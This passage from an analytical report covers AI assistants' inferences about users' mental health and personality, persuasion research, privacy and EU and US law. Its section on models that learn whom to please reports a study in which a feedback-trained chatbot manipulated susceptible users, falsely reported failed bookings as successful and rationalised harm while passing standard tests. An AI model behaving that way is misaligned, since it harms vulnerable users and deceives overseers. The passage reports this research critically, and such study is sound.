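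Alerts may also do less visible harm, because people who expect one may stop confiding in the assistant. Suppose 1,000 users would disclose suicidal thoughts and the assistant's replies would lead 200 of them to get help. An alert that raised this rate from 20% to 25% would help 50 more people if everyone kept talking. But if more than a fifth of the 1,000 users stopped disclosing, fewer people would get help than before. Nobody seems to have measured how many users react this way, so companies can't yet judge whether alerts help overall.

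Missed cases are easier to demonstrate. Common Sense Media's testers, posing as teenagers on newly linked accounts, discussed self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert to the parent. Fowler reports four alerts in the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but the testers also saw failures well after that. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* also notes that teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account get the teen version without alerts.

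When clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the teen version launched and 23% afterwards. But after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, which may be better advice in some cases. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults, so it isn't a neutral judge, but ChatGPT failed these tests even when the testers stated the danger plainly.

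Naming a hotline may not be enough either. Moore and colleagues found that many participants went through repeated crises while chatting. They suggest that crisis responders could review flagged conversations and join them directly. That might help people who would never phone a stranger, but every false alarm would take up a trained person's time and expose a private conversation.

### Asking the user

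An assistant can ask how someone is instead of trying to infer it. It could fix the second paragraph of the cover letter and then add, "That's three late nights in a row. How are you holding up?" The writer could say that the application is due on Friday, admit that things have been bad for months, or ignore the question. Any of these would be a better basis for the next reply than a guess based on the writer's use of pronouns.

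A question also needs much less evidence than an alert, because a mistaken question does little harm. Anthropic already counts clarifying questions as one sign of a good response in its longer tests. Bringing up suicide needn't be harmful, either. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, though they add that it requires sensitivity to each person's circumstances, and chatbots may lack that sensitivity.

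One objection to asking users directly is that people in trouble often say they are fine. Asking gives them a chance to disclose, but an assistant that accepts "I'm fine" as proof may become less alert than if it had never asked. It could instead treat the answer as one more piece of evidence and still respond if the person later hints at something worse.

People may also not want to be asked. Min and colleagues note that checking in after a crisis could prevent a relapse or be an unwelcome reminder, and that users may have chosen not to return to the subject. Someone who came for help with a spreadsheet might reasonably feel watched if asked. If a company used the ChatGPT depression classifier to decide whom to ask, false alarms would prompt most of the questions. Asking about something the user has just mentioned is less intrusive, because the user can see what prompted it.

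The assistant must also be able to respond well to the user's answer. Common Sense Media found that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. An assistant that invites a disclosure and then responds badly could leave the user worse off than if it had only helped with the cover letter. If someone has already described a plan to kill themselves, the assistant should offer crisis help straight away, whatever else it asks.

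## Using inferences to influence users

An assistant that notices that the cover-letter writer is tired and discouraged could suggest finishing the letter in the morning. A company could use the same observation to show the writer an advert for a CV-writing service at two in the morning, when they may be less careful with money. Targeting the advert would not require latent inference, because the writer has said that they are up late, are unhappy with the letter and have nobody to ask. Inferences give a company extra influence only if they reveal something users haven't disclosed, such as what wording would appeal to an anxious person.

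How accurate the inferences have to be depends on who is using them and what a mistake costs.

| Who | What they can see | What they want | How accurate they must be | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Full histories, saved memories, times of use, users' ratings of replies | Time spent, subscriptions, advertising income | Not very, because small gains add up over millions of users | Field experiments on social media, not chatbots |
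| An advertiser | Usually campaign results, not conversations | Clicks and sales | Not very, unless badly matched adverts put people off | Field experiments with disputed designs, and many experiments on people's ratings of adverts |
| A third-party app | Whatever users type into it | Sales, or data to sell | Moderately, but it can ask questions | A test of covert personality assessment, but not of influence |
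| An outsider with leaked logs | Whatever the leak contains, perhaps without names | Money from fraud or blackmail | Very, when the target is one person, though a disclosure may be enough | Tests on donated logs, not on a real leak |
| A model that has learned to please | The conversation and any saved memories | No aim of its own, but training favours replies that users rate highly | Depends on how other users react to its mistakes | Experiments with simulated users |

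The platform is best placed to use inferences to influence users. Zaman and Garimella point out that a chatbot company selling adverts can infer people's interests from their questions, so it doesn't need the tracking cookies that online advertisers have long relied on. An app developer sees less text but writes the chatbot's hidden instructions, so it could copy the bot that covertly assessed people's personalities while chatting with them.

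### From a trait to a purchase

To influence someone through a trait, a company has to infer the trait, write a message that suits it, and get the person to act on the message. If each step affects behaviour only through the next one, the standardised effects multiply:

effect on behaviour = accuracy of the inference (r) × effect of the trait on the message's appeal × link between appeal and behaviour

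Two experiments give rough values for the last two terms. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), 192 people rated iPhone adverts that GPT-3 had written for different personalities. For each additional standard deviation of extraversion, people rated the advert written for extraverts 0.35 standard deviations higher, relative to the other adverts. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people rated charities' social media posts and divided a small bonus between the charities and themselves. The ratings correlated .34 with the donations.

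The table combines these values with the accuracy of extraversion scores from earlier sections.

| Source of the extraversion score | Accuracy (r) | Effect on the advert's appeal | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 1.00 | .35 | .12 |
| Chatbot that covertly assesses personality | .54 | .19 | .06 |
| GPT-4 reading Facebook posts | .32 | .11 | .04 |
| Plain assistant | .09 | .03 | .01 |

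The last column is only an illustration, because it combines data on phones and charities from different groups of people. Someone who already likes a charity may rate its posts highly and give it money whatever the wording, which would make the last link look stronger than it is. A message could also change behaviour without seeming persuasive. Still, even perfect knowledge of someone's extraversion gives a company only modest influence here, and the company loses most of that if it relies on scores from ordinary requests.

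In the iPhone experiment, people said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advert for each standard deviation of extraversion. By the same calculation, the figure would be about $3 if a company had only the plain assistant's scores. It may be even smaller, because Matz and colleagues ran a preregistered follow-up where each person saw only one version of the advert, and found no reliable effect on what people would pay. Extraverts said they would spend more on the phone whichever version they saw.

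### Personality-matched adverts on Facebook

A team led by the psychologist Sandra Matz tested both inferring people's personalities and using those inferences to influence them. Their three field experiments on Facebook, published in 2017, reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers matched adverts to people's extraversion or openness, which they inferred from traces of online behaviour rather than questionnaires. Matched adverts produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

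These results are valuable because people were spending their own money. But "up to" refers to the best results rather than the average, and relative gains can sound large even when few people buy. If 10 people in 10,000 would buy after seeing the mismatched advert, a 50% increase means 15 would buy after seeing the matched one.

The main objection is that, even during a test, Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts will respond, rather than to people at random. Suppose half of an audience shop online often and click on 2% of adverts, and the other half click on 1%. Two adverts are equally good, but frequent shoppers make up 80% of the people who see the matched advert and only 20% of those who see the mismatched one. The click rates will be 1.8% and 1.2%, so the matched advert will appear to be 50% better even though its wording made no difference.

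Braun and Schwartz (2024) documented this problem, which they call "divergent delivery", in an online advertising experiment. They conclude that such tests mix the effect of an advert's content with the effect of the platform's targeting. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes a similar problem. Its analyses suggest that Meta did not distribute the study's adverts at random, and the researchers had too little information about individual viewers to measure the resulting bias.

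Uneven delivery could have exaggerated or partly hidden the effect of personality matching in the 2017 experiments, so I would not treat the 40% and 50% figures as estimates of that effect. But the objection is less reassuring about platforms. If software can find the people most likely to buy without anyone measuring their extraversion, a company can profit from differences between users without inferring any trait a psychologist would recognise.

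### Adverts that ChatGPT tailors

Language models make it easy to write a different message for each person. Matz and colleagues used simple instructions, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven experiments with 1,788 people in total, they tested 33 matches between a message and a trait, moral outlook or political ideology. Thirty had effects in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant. Openness and extraversion gave the most consistent results, while matching adverts to agreeableness never worked.

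Most of these tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. If extraverts prefer an extraverted advert to an introverted one, that may only be because the introverted advert puts them off. A company deciding whether to build personality profiles needs to know whether a tailored advert works better than an untailored one.

Matz and colleagues tested this in their last experiment with 297 returning participants whose personality scores they already had. ChatGPT wrote each person an advert based on their most extreme trait. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both adverts, the difference was $58. They found no reliable difference for Nike sneakers in either comparison. A holiday may give a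 writer more to tailor, since one person can go to Rome for the nightclubs and another for the museums.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes similar matching with ten real political adverts. People rated an advert as more persuasive when its estimated appeal to open-minded readers was close to their own openness score. Here too, the readers' scores came from a questionnaire, and the study measured ratings rather than votes.

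Telling people they are being targeted doesn't seem to protect them much. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the adverts for different personalities, and found no reliable change in the matching effects. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that pop-up warnings before targeted political adverts did not remove the benefit of targeting either.

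### Comparisons with a good generic argument

Tailoring has produced much smaller benefits in political experiments. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four issues. Some people read a message tailored to their own demographic and political details, some read one tailored to the wrong details, and others read the best generic message GPT-4 could write.

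Generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points on average, correctly tailored messages by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The gap between the generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance. But on sanctions against China, the tailored messages did reliably worse, moving opinion by 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the generic ones. Using more details made no reliable difference, and nine were no better than one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written messages for a stereotype of each group, which many members would find unconvincing.

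*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz that demographics are the wrong information for personalizing messages. People may not care much about their age group or party, but a message that suits their personality or moral values could still persuade them. Hackenburg and Margetts agree in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their own result doesn't rule this out.

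*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that gave models better information than demographics. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. One form of personalisation gave the model the person's opinion on the issue and their explanation of it. Other versions were trained on these answers together with nine demographic and political details.

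Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Conversations in which the model was told only "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.34 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about 5%. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, more than five times as much as personalisation. Asking it to appeal to people's moral values was less persuasive than the basic instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so confident falsehoods may be a bigger risk than personalisation.

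The 0.43 points may understate what models can do with knowledge of a user. Even a model given no information in advance could learn people's objections as they talked and adjust its arguments, so the experiment measured only the benefit of starting with a profile. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't give the models personality scores, so using psychological traits might have a stronger effect.

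The most impressive-sounding result comes from a 2025 experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which GPT-4 debated people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information, and that its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than a human's without such information. The two figures appear to be the same result in different units, because odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 64.4%. The information was demographic, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). The comparison can't show how much the information helped, because GPT-4 differed from the human debaters in many other ways.

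Other research mostly supports the sceptics. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation, too few to calculate an average effect.

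The table summarises the experiments that compared tailored and generic messages and reported what the writer knew.

| Experiment | What the writer knew | Source of the information | Tailored against generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait | Questionnaire | Better for a trip to Rome, no reliable difference for sneakers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political details | Readers | No better |
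| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographics | Users | 0.43 points better |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics and religiosity | Readers | No better in one experiment, better in another |

In all of these experiments, people supplied the information about themselves. None had a model infer a trait from someone's writing and then use that inference to persuade them, which is what an assistant would have to do. The 2017 Facebook experiments did rely on inferred traits, but people wrote the adverts and Facebook chose who saw them.

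### When the profile is wrong

Messages tailored to wrong inferences about the reader can backfire. Caffier and colleagues showed people posts from six cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some were correctly tailored to the reader, and some were falsely tailored, meaning they were written for the reader's opposite. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion. In the first experiment, with 658 people, correct tailoring raised no more money than a generic post, and false tailoring reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the available bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones.

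Suppose a profile is right for some people and completely wrong for everyone else. As with a detector's threshold, tailoring is worthwhile only if the share of correct profiles is greater than

loss from a wrong profile / (loss from a wrong profile + gain from a right one)

For donations in the second experiment, correct tailoring produced a gain of 2.6 percentage points and false tailoring a loss of 0.1, so a profile that was right 4% of the time would be worth using. Accuracy mattered much more for the posts that GPT-4.5 wrote, which people could like or dislike. On a scale from −1 to 1, correct tailoring raised the average reaction from .65 to .68, while false tailoring lowered it to .46, so a profile would have to be right 86% of the time to be worth using.

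Neither threshold is precise, because the gain of .03 could easily be due to chance, and a real profile would usually be partly right. The bonus was also only 10 cents. But the calculation shows why an advertiser can't assume that weak inferences are harmless to its own campaign. If people dislike messages aimed at someone else, the advertiser may do better with one good advert for everybody.

A chatbot can also affect people's feelings without reliably changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot asking for donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. An assistant could therefore seem more sympathetic to a lonely user without having much more influence over what they buy.

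### Models that learn whom to please

An assistant can learn to treat susceptible people differently even if nobody asks it to. Developers can train models on users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. This training makes replies that users like more common, even when those replies harm them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with simulated users. In one set of conversations, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges, such as wanting to return to drugs. Some would approve if the chatbot encouraged these urges, while the others preferred sensible advice. The chatbot was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers repeatedly collected its replies, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rate them as the users would, and trained the chatbot on the ratings.

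Williams and colleagues report that when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, a chatbot learned to give it to them while still advising the others properly. It could identify these users because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on it. They also report that the exact cue didn't matter, and that the result held even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

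A model can learn to respond to a user's psychological state without ever producing a statement such as "this user is lonely". Training connects features of a conversation with replies that get good ratings, so if people who write in a certain way tend to reward flattery, the model can learn to flatter people who write that way. Its developers may not know which features it is responding to. A company could therefore prohibit inferences about mental illness and still train a model to exploit some users who are mentally ill.

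Accuracy still matters. In an invented example, encouraging a harmful act raises approval among susceptible users from 20% to 90%, but lowers it among everyone else from 80% to 10%. By the same formula as for wrong profiles, encouragement earns better ratings only when the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 50%. If 2% of users are susceptible, a cue would have to be 49 times as common among them as among other users (a likelihood ratio of 49) to reach that threshold. The simulated users' descriptions could provide cues that strong, but the classifier built from real ChatGPT histories had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

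Milder flattery requires much less accuracy in identifying susceptible users. If it lowers other users' approval only from 80% to 75%, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a cue that is 3.5 times as common among susceptible users would be enough. Flattery that most people barely notice may therefore be the learned behaviour most likely to appear with real users, rather than open encouragement of drug use.

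The harmful behavior could also be hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language were no different from before training. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful replies. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. But in a separate task, where the chatbot booked tickets, filtering led it to stop falsely reporting that failed bookings had succeeded and instead try to talk users out of booking.

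The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, because in it the chatbot almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Williams and colleagues found similar problems in a few other models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the models were much less capable than current assistants, and no real people took part. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show that this has happened in a commercial product.

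### Leaked and anonymised logs

Someone who obtains chat logs can search them for people to exploit without running an assistant. Zaman and Garimella point out that logs already leave the platform in several ways, including research releases and court orders, usually after someone has removed names and other identifying details. Their tests on donated ChatGPT histories showed that a model can often still infer country and gender from such logs.

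The study compared ChatGPT logs with Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users. The table shows the same language model's F1 scores, weighted by group size.

| Target | ChatGPT logs | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | .78 | .73 | .68 |
| Voting preference | .52 | .46 | .43 |
| Religion | .71 | .75 | .83 |
| Monthly income | .56 | .62 | .55 |

Chat logs were about as revealing as search histories, though better for some purposes than others. A political campaign could try to infer voting preferences from them, but it would often be wrong. The persuasion experiments also suggest that even correct political details make a message little more persuasive than a generic one. The researchers did not test whether logs without disclosures still reveal personality or mental health.

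For fraud or blackmail, what people disclose is probably more dangerous than what a model infers about them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied the same group of 1,057 users and classified 21% of 179,057 conversations as containing personal health information. Most of this information was fairly harmless, such as a user's age in a question about exercise. About 3.6% of all conversations fell into the two highest risk categories, which cover details such as a stigmatised condition or a named hospital.

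The researchers also examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT's earlier memory system had saved about 766 of the users. One note, whose identifying details they changed, recorded that the user was receiving treatment for opioid addiction. A blackmailer with access to that note would not need to read months of conversations or infer anything.

According to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT saved 95% of the notes without an explicit request. They identified requests by looking for phrases such as "remember this" in the user's preceding message, so they may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. They also argue that ChatGPT disproportionately saves the riskiest health details. Their figures don't show this clearly, since 3.6% of both notes and conversations were in the two highest risk categories. Stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of the health information in notes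 (4.7%) than in conversations (8.1%).

Removing names would make blackmail harder, because the outsider would first have to identify the user. Removing disclosures would make it harder still, but some clues would remain. If someone deleted every sentence in which the cover-letter writer mentions being tired, worried or alone, the log would still contain three nights of requests about a job application, all sent after midnight.

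## Consent, privacy and law

Consent has the same weakness as deleting disclosures from a log, because neither covers what a model can infer from the rest of the text. By accepting the assistant's terms of use, the cover-letter writer agreed to let a company process whatever they typed. They could not have known what a model would infer from it, because that depends on the model and on what other people have revealed about themselves. The 766 people in Sehgal and colleagues' study agreed to answer a depression questionnaire. A company could train a classifier on answers like theirs and run it on the messages of people who would have refused to answer.

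Being careful about what they write doesn't protect users much. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to anticipate what a language model could infer from a text and to reword the text to prevent those inferences. Someone who let a company keep their conversations in 2024 also had no way of knowing what a 2026 model could infer from them.

The classifier may also be wrong. At the accuracy reached with ChatGPT histories, about two in three users flagged as depressed would be flagged in error. Those users have lost no secret, but the company may still treat them as depressed. Unlike a patient who agrees to a blood test, someone flagged by a hidden classifier doesn't know what is being tested and can't ask for the result, so the consent problem remains even when accuracy is poor.

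### Contextual integrity

We can judge a flow of information by whether it goes where people would expect, rather than by whether they consented. This is the basis of contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, under which a flow is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the kind of information, who receives it and on what terms. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist. Sending them to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine, even if the patient had once signed a form allowing it.

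By this standard, the assistant can reasonably suggest emailing the draft to a friend because the flatmate is away, but selling that detail to a dating app would be improper.

It is harder to say which norms apply to an inference, because nobody sent it. The writer supplied some facts so that the assistant could fix a paragraph, and "may be lonely" is new information derived from those facts. Monteiro and colleagues treat making, storing and sharing an inference as three separate steps, each with its own norms, so an accurate inference can be improper at any step.

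One weakness of the theory is that the norms for chatbots are new and companies help to set them. If every assistant profiles its users for long enough, people will come to expect it. The theory also gives no clear answer when norms conflict, such as when someone confides suicidal thoughts in a conversation they regard as private.

### What users thought of inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories. After about 15 minutes of browsing, each person rated 12 inferences. They had picked six themselves, and the system added the six it scored as most sensitive among the rest, one from each category. (One person had only 11, which makes 215 in total.)

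The 18 participants felt more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.3 and 1.7 out of 5. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences they had expected. One woman saw an inference that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the system to work it out from her earlier conversations.

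Inaccurate inferences made participants uncomfortable far more often than accurate ones. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of them (9%). They seem to have rated 34 as inaccurate and been uncomfortable with 22 of those (65%). A more accurate system would probably have caused these users less discomfort overall. The accurate inferences that caused discomfort tended to concern things people had reason to hide, such as a legal record related to gender identity.

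Participants also judged 23 of the accurate inferences not useful. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

The table shows how comfortable people were, out of 5, with three uses of the inferences.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
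| Advertisers, to choose adverts | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside apps, to personalise actions | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform, but not with advertisers or outside apps. Even the nine people most concerned about privacy gave the platform an average of 3.56. However, the questions about the platform always described it using inferences to improve conversations, so the ratings can't separate the effect of who uses an inference from the effect of what it is used for. OpenAI now shows adverts based on the context of conversations, and the 3.75 rating doesn't show that people would accept a platform using inferences in that way. The figure for outside apps is also uncertain, because about half the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

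A sample of 18 people can show what kinds of objection users have, but not how common they are. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) felt some discomfort, which is compatible with a rate of about 52% to 94% among similar users. The participants were also fairly young Americans, and 15 of them used language models every day. People who will load their chat history into a research tool may worry less about privacy than those who won't. The inferences came from a system the researchers built, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT would draw or keep the same ones.

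A larger survey found more concern, though it asked about chat data in general. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 people rated their privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations at 63.6 on average, on a scale whose midpoint appears to be 50. They tended to disagree that their chat data would stay private. The two results are compatible, since Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which seeing a privacy dashboard reduced people's concern.

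### Inferred health data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include data about health, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is explicit consent, which users would not normally give by agreeing to general terms of use.

If a user types "I have depression", that is plainly health data. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that publishing data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly also counts as processing special-category data. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The declarations named spouses or partners, from which a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation.

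The ruling concerns sexual orientation, but the court's reasoning also covers health. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin but data "concerning" health. The court rejected the reading that "concerning" requires a more direct link, noting that the GDPR defines health data as data that reveal someone's past, current or future physical or mental health status. *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* (2022), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, likewise concludes that the protection extends to inferred information.

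A spouse's name is much stronger evidence of sexual orientation than how often someone writes "I" and "me" is of depression, but later judgments suggest that the difference does not matter. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. A note that the cover-letter writer "may be depressed" would therefore very likely count as health data, however weak the evidence for it.

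It is less clear whether the protection also covers the messages from which a model draws its inferences. If a message counts as health data whenever a model could infer something about health from it, almost any long chat history would qualify, even one containing only spreadsheet questions sent at two in the morning. Personality traits such as extraversion and neuroticism are not special categories of data, so a company that infers them only has to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, unless the inferred traits also reveal something about health.

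The strict rule also affects crisis detection, because a classifier that records suicidal statements is processing health data even though it infers nothing. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, and someone typing to a chatbot usually isn't. A company in the EU therefore needs explicit consent or another exception, such as a national law that authorises the processing.

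These rules still applied in early December 2026, although the EU was revising the GDPR. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the European Commission had decided not to change the definition of sensitive data. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and kept the existing definition of personal data. The member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

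### Emotion recognition and exploitation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists systems that infer emotions from written text as outside the ban, so the ban would not stop an employer from monitoring the mood of staff through their written messages.

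A system that infers emotions from how someone types can still fall under the ban. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines count keystroke patterns as biometric data. An employer could therefore infer from the words of a message that its author is miserable without breaking the ban, but not from how haltingly they typed it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

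The EU AI Act classes any emotion recognition it doesn't ban as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. High-risk systems need measures such as risk management and human oversight, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for these duties to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026, but it doesn't require companies to tell them that the AI is inferring their mood from what they write.

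The Act's bans on manipulation matter more for text. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so it could cover a chatbot that has learned from user ratings to encourage drug use among susceptible people, even if nobody at the company intended it.

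However, many states a model might infer don't fit the list. Lasting, severe depression might count as a disability, but a bad week, a lonely evening or an anxious temperament probably wouldn't. A separate ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the target is, but it also requires significant harm. Showing the cover-letter writer an advert for a CV-writing service at two in the morning would probably break neither ban.

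### American state laws

In the United States, most of the new rules come from the states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes 12 laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most apply only to chatbots that seem humanlike and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Five, including Colorado's and Connecticut's, use definitions that cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

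All 12 laws require companies to have a procedure for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to crisis services. Because the laws refer to what users express, a company can comply by responding to disclosures, without searching for hidden distress. Three states add requirements for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon, for example, requires companies to use clinical best practice in deciding how a chatbot should respond when someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

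The laws encourage companies to infer users' ages. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. A California law signed in September 2026 requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). New York's new law on children and chatbots, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to delete age data once they have finished verifying a user, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

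Tobey and colleagues also list eight states with laws specifically about mental health chatbots. Utah's law bars companies from selling users' messages or using them to target adverts, with some exceptions. Illinois bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. Neither rule would normally cover a general assistant helping with a cover letter.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, addresses inference more directly. It defines health data to include information that an algorithm has inferred from data unrelated to health. Companies must get consent to collect such data unless they need the data to provide what the consumer asked for. An assistant can fix a paragraph without knowing whether the user is depressed, so a depression score would seem to require separate consent.

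States can also use older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Remedies and what they cost in a crisis

A language model forms assumptions about its user as it reads, so the simplest remedy, forbidding any inference without the user's consent, cannot be applied literally. A workable rule would forbid an assistant to store or act on a latent inference without asking the user. This rule would do little harm in a crisis today, because current safeguards rely mainly on disclosures. If detectors improved, it would do more harm, since people who hide a crisis may also be the least likely to agree to screening.

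Another remedy is to let users see and correct what an assistant has concluded about them. Some participants in the Carnegie Mellon study wanted this. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the assistant should show the messages behind each inference, so that users can judge whether the evidence supports it. That would suit wrong inferences, which were the most likely to upset people.

Letting users see and delete what an assistant infers about them works less well for mental health. People don't always recognise their own depression, so deleting "may be depressed" doesn't show that the inference was false. Someone planning suicide could delete the note that would have led the assistant to respond carefully. A visible profile could also harm people who share a device with a controlling partner. But if safety notes are hidden, nobody outside the company can correct them, and OpenAI found errors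 in some of them during its own tests. A reasonable compromise would be to let users see and dispute a safety note, while the assistant keeps the dated original message for a short time.

Limits on use and transfer seem to offer the most protection for the least loss. A company could be allowed to use signs of suicidal intent to offer help but forbidden to use them for advertising. The 18 participants were much less comfortable with advertising uses than with uses that improve conversations. These limits would not impair crisis detection unless it involved telling someone else, which users can approve in advance, for example by naming a trusted contact. The participants also wanted to approve each action by an outside app, but Monteiro and colleagues warn that constant requests could become an unmanageable burden. Limits on use and transfer are also hard to enforce from outside, because a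 model trained on users' ratings or purchases could learn to exploit their moods even if no advertiser received data about those moods.

Time limits on storage suit inferences about temporary states better than inferences about lasting traits. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers only the previous two weeks, so an inference of low mood from March is a poor guide to June. But deleting everything quickly would lose useful context, because a hint on Monday can change the meaning of a question on Thursday. Past self-harm stays relevant for much longer, since people treated in hospital for it are far more likely than others to harm themselves in the following year. A company could therefore delete inferences about mood after a few weeks but keep an explicit disclosure of self-harm for longer, if the user agrees. Deleting an inference does little for privacy if the company keeps the conversation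 it came from.
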